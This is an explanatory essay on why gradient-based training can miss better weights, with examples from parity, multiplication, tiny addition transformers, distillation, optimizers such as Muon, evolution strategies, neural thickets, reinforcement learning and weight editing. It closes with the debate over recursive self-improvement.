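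Gradient descent can learn a parity that depends on only a few inputs. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four inputs out of up to 30. Every kind learned the task within 100,000 steps, though not in every run. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the total number of inputs, with a larger exponent for parities of more inputs. The networks were not guessing at random, because some of a million trials would then have succeeded unusually early, and none did. Barak and colleagues also proved that, in an idealized network, the error stays above 49% for almost all of training while the weights on the relevant inputs slowly grow.

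Two qualifications apply to the general result. If no labels are wrong, the examples contain enough information to identify the subset, and ordinary algebra can recover it quickly. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) also shows that SGD can learn parities with small batches and specially prepared starting weights. The difficulty is reaching the solution from ordinary starting weights. One result for transformers resembles Hänni's isolated crater. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites work that constructs a transformer that can compute parity and finds that its loss oscillates strongly close to some of the key parameters.

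### Features that take the gradient from others

Training can also miss a feature that would have lowered the loss by itself, if the network learns an easier one first. With the logarithmic loss and two classes, the gradient from an example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. That probability starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.0067 once an easy feature puts the right answer ahead by 5 in log-odds. The gradient for a second feature that also predicts the answer is then about 75 times smaller than at the start. Rémi Tachet des Combes, Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in 2018.

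Gradient starvation contributes to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions. Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated this bias in 2020 with images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The networks reached nearly perfect accuracy. When the researchers then paired the digits and photographs at random, the networks' answers still matched the digit nearly every time but matched the photograph only about half the time. The networks had ignored the photographs, although the same architectures can learn to tell cars from trucks.

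These networks had a training loss close to the lowest possible, so they were not at a bad minimum, but they lacked a second mechanism for images in which the digit is missing or misleading. Simplicity bias can also help, because label noise is usually complicated and a network biased toward simple functions is less likely to memorize it.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found both effects with parities of half the input bits. Transformers were more robust to wrong labels than plain fully connected networks, but had more difficulty learning long parities, even with a lot of data. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so these differences may not be due to architecture alone.

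Paren also found that a transformer twice as wide, with 30 times as many examples and twice as many training steps, did worse than the original. The wider transformer saw each example about 21 times, compared with 320 for the original. With large datasets, accuracy on the training examples also stayed low, so the problem was slow learning, not overfitting. When he increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the effect weakened but did not disappear.

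### The middle digits of a product

The same kind of failure occurs in multiplication. To multiply 12 by 34, you add up the digit products in each column, along with any carry from the column to its right. From right to left, the column sums are 8, 6 + 4 = 10, and 3 + 1 = 4, where the 1 is carried, which gives 408. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten digit products.

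In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 such problems. The model wrote each answer from the last digit to the first. It soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the other four. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. These figures did not change between 13 and 60 passes over the data, and a 12-layer model did no better.

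The small model could represent a solution, though. Bai and colleagues trained another model with the same architecture on examples that included the written steps of the calculation, and removed a few more steps on each pass. By the end, the model received only the two numbers and got every test answer right. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved them from there.

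They then found a simpler remedy, which kept the ordinary training examples but added an auxiliary loss that trained two heads in the second layer to predict the running sum of each column. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy, again learning the outer digits before the inner ones.

A likely reason is that a partly correct calculation improves the prediction of the running sum. A model that includes three of a column's four products can predict that sum better than one that includes two. The digit itself is the remainder after dividing the sum by 10, so a missing product can change it to almost any other digit. The ordinary loss therefore falls little when the calculation is only partly correct, as with parity.

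Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen something similar in 2017. They trained networks to predict the parity of the number of upward-sloping lines in a set of images. Networks that also got a label for each line learned much faster, and when the sets had enough images, networks without those labels made no progress. Intermediate steps make plain parity easier as well. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) cites a proof that transformers can learn a parity of k inputs by reasoning in about log k steps. With eight inputs, a model could multiply them in pairs, multiply the four results in pairs, and then multiply the remaining two.

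Bai and colleagues describe the failed model as stuck in a local optimum. They infer this from the flat loss and did not examine the curvature, so the model could instead be at a saddle or on a plateau that it would leave after much longer training. Not all transformers fail at multiplication, and Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned one with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy.

### A different layout

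Bai and colleagues say that transformers have trouble learning to combine digits that are far apart. Wei (2026) disputes this diagnosis in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the digits are far apart only because the numbers are written in a line.

Wei writes two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of its row's and column's digits. For 3 times 3, which is 11 times 11 in binary, all four cells contain 1. The diagonals add up to 1, 2 and 1, and carrying gives 1001, which is 9. A computer can do all this in small steps that each involve only neighboring cells.

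A convolutional network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step in about 15 seconds of training. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, then applied it repeatedly to longer ones. It solved every test problem, including 50 with 4,096-bit numbers. Five other networks, including transformers, also learned the single step perfectly but failed on longer numbers when they applied it repeatedly.

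Wei's task was easier because the numbers were binary, the grid already contained all the digit products, and the network saw the correct next state after every step during training. Wei had therefore divided the problem into pieces that a network can learn separately, a division that Bai's model failed to discover. The experiment supports the claim that the layout makes multiplication hard, but it doesn't show that training can find a good layout.

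Both studies fit the idea that training succeeds when it rewards the pieces of a solution. Bai and colleagues did this with an extra loss, and Wei did it with the grid and the step-by-step examples.

### AdderBoard

If training misses compact solutions, people should be able to set weights by hand in networks smaller than any that training can produce. AdderBoard, a contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos started in early 2026, lets them try. The goal is to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random problems. The contest grew out of a test of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whose trained models had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Other participants soon got much lower:

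| Smallest entry | Weights set by hand | Weights found by training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late February 2026 | 36 parameters | 311 parameters |
| Mid-April 2026 | 10 parameters | 62 parameters |

The trained model was 8.6 times as large as the hand-set one in February and 6.2 times as large in April. The ratio changed quickly, so it partly reflects how much effort people have put into each category.

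It also depends on what counts as a parameter. A number that the model uses in several places counts once. Position encodings that follow a fixed formula don't count, but learned ones do. Contestants can therefore move knowledge about addition out of the weights and into the design. For example, a table that represents the ten digits as points in a plane has 20 numbers, but the 62-parameter model computes the points from a formula for an arc, which uses only three. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets out stricter rules for a rival contest, in which parameters that stay fixed during training also count.

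The architectures also differ. The 10-parameter model represents each token with two numbers and the 62-parameter model with three, and they share weights in different ways. To isolate the effect of training, someone would have to train the 10-parameter design from many random starts, or set the weights of the 62-parameter design by hand and see how many it needs.

In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Ziming Liu gives a reason why a compact solution can be hard to learn. He replaced attention with a short convolution, which combines each column with its two neighbors to the right, using weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If the column sums are 4, 9 and 12, the result is 4 + 0.9 + 0.12 = 5.02, and its whole part is the correct digit, 5. With weights set by hand, this method needs about ten parameters and gets 99.5% of answers right. Liu says training has trouble finding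 weights in such exact proportions, and some ReLU units may be dead from the start. The network he trained successfully had 181 parameters.

The training data also affect whether a network finds the solution. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained model with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test problems right, though it was not on the leaderboard in April. Long chains of carries are rare in random problems, because a column passes on a carry only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Zarechnev included many such chains early in training and then gradually reduced their share. With an earlier version of this method, about one in ten runs of a 75-parameter model learned to add, while all three runs of a 74-parameter model did with the new version. Three runs is a tiny sample, and the project page describes the write-up as a weekend project, but the two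 designs are almost identical, so the earlier runs probably failed because of how they were trained.

### Learning from a larger network

Zarechnev suggests, but has not tested, using his 57-parameter model to teach an even smaller one. This is distillation, a version of the teacher-student setting in which the teacher is itself a trained network, usually larger than the student. If a student does better than an identical network trained directly on the data, then ordinary training did not find the better weights that the small network could hold, as also seems to happen with lottery tickets.

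Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana reported such a case in 2014, in a study of networks that recognize the sounds in recorded speech. The table shows their error rates on test recordings:

| Network | What it learned from | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | labels | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | the teacher's outputs | 21.6% |
| Three hidden layers, similar number of parameters | labels | 21.9% |
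| Teacher (several convolutional networks combined) | labels | 18.5% |

The shallow network trained on a teacher's outputs did slightly better than the deeper one trained on labels. Ba and Caruana suggested that deep networks may succeed partly because they suit current training methods, and not only because of what they can represent.

But a teacher's outputs also contain more information than labels. If a recording sounds between "b" and "p", the label gives only one of them, while the teacher might assign a probability of 70% to one and 25% to the other. Training on these probabilities can reduce overfitting and the effect of mistakes in the labels, so the lower test error may not come from a better fit to the training data.

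In 2025 Dan Busbridge and colleagues studied distillation on a much larger scale, with language models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Students learned faster than models trained on text alone when both had a limited amount of text. With enough text and computation, the models trained on text alone did as well. A stronger teacher could make a student worse if the gap between them was too large. For these models, distillation mainly reduces the training needed, and there is no sign that ordinary training leaves them permanently stuck at weights a teacher could have helped them avoid.

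### When the correct network is not a minimum

In the parity and multiplication examples, the correct solution has the lowest possible loss, but training fails to reach it. Sometimes the correct solution isn't at a minimum of the training loss. In 2024 Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir showed this for an artificial language whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb.

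A small recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and can handle this language at practically any length by counting. The researchers set the weights of such a network by hand and compared it with trained ones. The hand-built network was correct, but its weights were not at an optimum of the usual loss.

The reason is that a finite sample has accidental patterns. Suppose that after each a, the next symbol is another a with probability 0.7, and that only one string in the training set reaches 20 a's and none goes further. After the 20th a, the correct network gives b a probability of 0.3, so its loss on that symbol is 1.2. A network that has learned to predict b at this point has a loss of almost zero. Its training loss is lower, but it will be wrong about longer strings. More data reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

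Lan and colleagues tried common ways to limit overfitting, including penalties on the size of the weights, dropout and early stopping, but the correct network was still not the optimum. Weight penalties can even disfavor the correct network, because exact counting requires units that switch almost completely on or off, which usually takes large weights. In a 2025 follow-up, Matan Abudy and colleagues started training from correct networks, and training with the standard objectives moved the weights away from them.

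Both groups had more success with a different objective, minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data with the network's help. In the example, treating the 20th a as a special case saves 1.7 bits on one string, but storing the number 20 takes about 5 bits, so the exception increases the total. The correct network scored best on this objective. Because the number of bits changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, the researchers searched for networks with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradient descent. They have done this only for very small networks and artificial languages.

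In cases like this, a better optimizer would not help, because reaching a lower training loss would move the network further from the correct solution.

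## Up to 2026: ways past the solution that training found

The transformers that failed at multiplication could have solved it with better weights, and adding an auxiliary loss was enough for one of them to learn such weights. Researchers have also looked for better weights by changing the optimizer, combining or enlarging trained networks, searching at random, and editing weights directly. Several of these methods start from a trained network, so their results also indicate how much better nearby weights can be.

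### A different optimizer

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimizer affects which solution training finds as well as how fast it gets there. The architecture determines which functions a network can compute, and the optimizer limits which of those functions training can reach. They want researchers to design optimizers with the resulting solutions in mind, even if training takes longer.

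Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a good test case because developers now use it for large models such as DeepSeek-V4. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of perpendicular directions, each with its own strength. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far in the first as in the second. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1, so it moves the weights about equally far in both.

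*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon, in a linear network with small starting weights. Gradient descent learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and has to escape a saddle point before each one. Spectral gradient descent learns all the features at the same rate and avoids these saddles.

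But the slower route can lead to a better network. In one experiment, a linear network had seven inputs, each with its own code for the same four numbers, and seven outputs. It trained on 14 of the 49 input-output pairings. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fit these pairings perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers for the other 35, because it had learned one representation that all the pairings shared, while the spectral network had memorized each pairing separately. Muon itself did worse than SGD in another experiment. There, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes and then had to use a new step size.

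Muon can also generalize better. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of digits in which an added pixel gave away the label. Muon did better than SGD on images without the pixel if the pixel had been bright in training, but worse if it had been dim. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon learns associations that are rare in the training data better than Adam does.

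An optimizer's effect is hard to predict from its formula. Without its running averages, the optimizer Shampoo makes the same update as spectral gradient descent. When Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, Shampoo produced representations with fewer dimensions than SGD or Adam did, and less forgetting. In the experiment with 49 pairings, however, spectral gradient descent produced representations with more dimensions than SGD did. All these networks are tiny, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what Muon does to the solutions of large models.

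### Averaging and merging

Two networks at a distance d on opposite sides of a minimum with curvature λ each have a loss ½λd² above the minimum, and averaging their weights removes this excess. More generally, averaging m networks scattered independently around a minimum divides the expected excess by m. In 2025 Yunshui Li and colleagues at ByteDance averaged checkpoints from a single pretraining run. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 54.3 to 61.6. Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect, so averaging mostly let them see early how well the model would perform at the end of the run.

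Averaging can also improve finished models. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model many times with different settings. They averaged the weights of the resulting models, adding each one only if it improved accuracy on held-out images. The averaged model was 0.7 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than the best single model and took no more computation to run.

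Merging combines models with different skills. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned versions, then added the differences to the pretrained model. An image model with eight such differences added kept only about 91% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, because the changes partly interfere with each other.

These results show that training often stops at weights that are not the best in their basin. But averaging only combines solutions that training has found, and it fails if a barrier separates them.

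### Enlarging a trained network

Splitting a unit leaves the function unchanged, so a larger network can start with everything the smaller one has learned. Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens enlarged networks this way in 2015, adding a little noise so that the copies would not stay identical. In 2019 Qiang Liu, Lemeng Wu and Dilin Wang chose which units to split by calculating whether two copies of each unit could lower the loss by moving apart, which is possible even at a local minimum of the smaller network.

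Developers of language models more often copy whole layers, which does change the function because a copied layer acts twice. In 2023 Upstage took two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, removed the last 8 layers from one and the first 8 from the other, and stacked the rest to get 48 layers. After more pretraining, the model averaged 66.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. Some of this gain may come from the extra training.

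In a fairer comparison in 2024, Wenyu Du and colleagues built a 7-billion-parameter model by stacking copies of a smaller trained one. It needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that ordinary training reached after 300 billion. This saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't show that the enlarged model found a solution that ordinary training would never reach.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) improve a model without computing a gradient. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each update has three steps:

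1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the task, and rescale the scores so that they average zero.
3. Multiply each copy's noise by its score, average the results, and add a multiple of this average to the original weights.

They used the Countdown task, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 2, 3 and 4. ES raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 31.2% to 66.8%, while PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, reached 55.1%. The advantage was smaller in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), where a different model reached 75.1% with ES and 74.5% with GRPO, another common reinforcement-learning method.

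Thirty random directions seem far too few to search a space with billions of dimensions. Hoy and colleagues explain that only a few directions matter for the task, and that ES wanders at random in all the others. With d weights, T updates, N copies and a step size α, this random walk should move the weights a distance of about

√(α²dT/N)

For their 4-billion-parameter model and settings, this gives a distance of 87 after the first task. The measured distance was 87.3, and it grew to 123, 150 and 173 after the second, third and fourth tasks, close to the square-root growth of a random walk. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 on the first task. Although the two methods changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, accuracy did not collapse at the three points tested on the straight line between the resulting models.

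ES therefore does not seem to reach a different basin. Its success suggests that a trained model can improve a lot on a single task by moving a short distance in a few directions, and that it tolerates much larger movements in most other directions. These larger movements may still do some harm, since after four tasks the ES model had lost 3.7 points on MMLU, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8.

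*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports that ES makes models forget. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues dispute that the distance causes the forgetting. They found that a small share of larger weight changes accounted for the gains on the task, and that models kept most of their other abilities with suitable training settings. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets.

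### Neural thickets

If better weights are common near a trained model, a single random guess might find some. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, making 1,000 variants of each by adding random noise to its weights. The share of variants that beat the original on a task by at least a given margin increased with model size. The variants were mostly specialists, and those that gained the most on one task tended to do worse on others.

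This can happen even at a minimum of the pretraining loss, because that loss averages over many tasks. Suppose two tasks share one weight w and have losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Their average is lowest at w = 0, where both losses are 1. Moving w to 0.5 lowers the first loss to 0.25 and raises the second to 2.25.

Gan and Isola also reproduced the effect in a small network that continues curves. When the network had been pretrained on many types of curve, its random variants continued a straight line in many ways, some nearly correct. Variants of an untrained network were useless, and a network pretrained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly.

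They then used random guessing as a training method, called RandOpt. They scored up to 5,000 variants on a few examples, kept the best 50 and let them vote on each answer. As *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) explains, ES combines all the scores into one step, whereas RandOpt keeps the best variants as separate models. RandOpt often matched ES and reinforcement learning with the same training computation, but it needs 50 answers to each question instead of one. On GSM8K's math problems, it corrected only the format of the answer on 19.0% of the questions and the answer itself on 12.3%.

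Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt that they come from better weights nearby. They left the model's weights alone and added a fixed random number to the score of every token in its vocabulary. One variant might then always lean slightly toward "so" and another toward "thus". The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, for OLMo 3 7B:

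| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original model, one answer | 63.3% |
| Average of the weights of 50 selected variants | 62.0% |
| Vote over 50 random answers from the original model | 77.7% |
| Vote of the best 50 of 1,000 variants with changed weights | 74.7% |
| Vote of the best 50 of 5,000 variants with changed weights | 80.7% |
| Vote of the best 50 of 1,000 variants with changed token scores | 81.3% |

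Most of the improvement therefore comes from voting over varied answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will usually get the most votes. Selection adds more for weak models, whose random answers are too unreliable for a vote. Averaging the weights of the 50 variants barely helped, as expected, since most of the noise cancels and the average of 50 independent noise vectors is only about one-seventh as long as each of them.

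Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that useful specialists exist near the pretrained weights, and they did not test models with more than 7 billion parameters. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) still explains thickets in terms of weights, and argues that random noise finds useful variants when the region of weights that brings out a behavior is wide. But a high score for a vote of 50 variants is poor evidence that any one of them is much better than the original. Gan and Isola's own results also suggest this, because RandOpt did much worse when it kept only the best variant.

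### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Most developers improve pretrained models with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to math problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it use its existing abilities more reliably.

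They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that k tries include a success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises it to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@32 falls from 97% to 50%.

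Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning outperformed their base models at small k but did worse at large k. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this training can achieve, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning.

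The way GRPO works makes such a limit plausible. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. As with parity, training can lack a usable signal even when a solution exists. With a success rate of 0.1% and groups of eight, more than 99% of groups contain no correct answer.

Several replies argue that Yue's conclusion is too broad. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. In the same year Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a base model can reach the right answer by luck. They found that the trained models kept their lead at large k when the reasoning also had to be correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues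 that a model can go beyond its base if it trains on a suitable sequence of problems. Such a sequence could help because easier problems produce some successes to learn from.

The training method also matters. Ba and colleagues found that after training on GSM8K, GRPO models scored below their base models on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons, while ES models scored above theirs on average. But one of the tests was GPQA, a set of science questions that usually have four answer choices. Random guessing on four-choice questions gives a pass@16 of 99%, so a drop in pass@k on GPQA could just mean that the model guesses less.

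Part of the disagreement is about degree. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so even an ability that never shows up in a thousand tries is not strictly absent. If training raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in two, the model has a new ability for practical purposes, even though the base model could in principle have produced the same answers.

### Editing weights directly

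Researchers can also change specific weights on purpose. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", the layer receives a vector k and returns Wk, which helps later layers recall Paris. To make the layer return a vector v that leads to Rome instead, the simplest edit is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk)

The new matrix maps k to v and gives the same output as the old one for any vector perpendicular to k. ROME adjusts this formula to limit the effect on vectors that occur often.

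Such an edit can override the old fact without removing it. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where a fact appeared to be stored were not necessarily the best to edit, and that edits to other layers often worked as well. If several layers contribute to the answer "Paris", a strong enough push toward "Rome" in one of them changes the answer to the edited question. When the question is worded differently, the edited layer may receive a different vector, and the other layers can still produce "Paris". Self-repair can also restore part of what an edit removes.

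Later in 2023, Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tried to recover facts that editing had supposedly deleted from a 6-billion-parameter model. By looking for traces in its intermediate layers and rephrasing the question, they recovered the facts up to 38% of the time. Editing also works less well in realistic use than in standard tests. In 2025 Wanli Yang and colleagues found that the success rate fell from about 96% to 38.5% when models had to write their answers without hints from the test procedure.

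Someone editing a fact in a model knows what the model should output. Improving a skill by hand requires knowing which computation the weights should perform, as the AdderBoard contestants did for addition, but nobody knows how to write down the computation that would make a large model better at reasoning.

### From better weights to self-improvement

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own thinking algorithms would become better at making the next improvement, and that this loop could lead to very rapid progress. He had in mind a program that could read and rewrite its own code. For the argument to apply to a trained network, much better weights must exist for the same network, and a capable enough system must be able to find them.

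In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, Kaarel Hänni supports the first claim and says that gradient descent is far from the best practical learning algorithm. One of his examples is relevant to the second claim. A mathematician can find a definition by first listing what it has to satisfy, even if no series of small improvements leads to it. A system that understood a task could perhaps construct a solution the same way. Hänni does not argue that AI systems will improve themselves like this.

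People have done this on a small scale, with the hand-set weights for addition and the extra loss for multiplication. A system that could do the same for thousands of skills might make a network of the same size much more capable.

Skeptics answer that knowing better weights exist doesn't provide a way to find them. A programmer can read and replace parts of ordinary software, but training doesn't organize a network into such parts, and even attempts to change a single fact often fail. Random search doesn't solve this problem either. Gan and Isola found that the gains from RandOpt leveled off as they used more variants and larger models. They suggest that further improvement may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be extremely rare.

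On this view, a capable system would improve AI in the way researchers do now, by finding better data, objectives and architectures and then training a new model. Each round takes time and computing power, and the easiest improvements may come first. François Chollet made a broader version of this argument in 2017. He pointed out that science also builds on its own results, but argued that it advances at a roughly steady rate despite rapidly growing effort, because new bottlenecks keep appearing.

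Progress can be fast even if it requires new training runs. Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that a learning algorithm closer to the brain's could produce a sudden jump in ability with relatively little computation. Such a jump would also come from a new training run, so even very fast progress would not require a system to find better weights for its own network.
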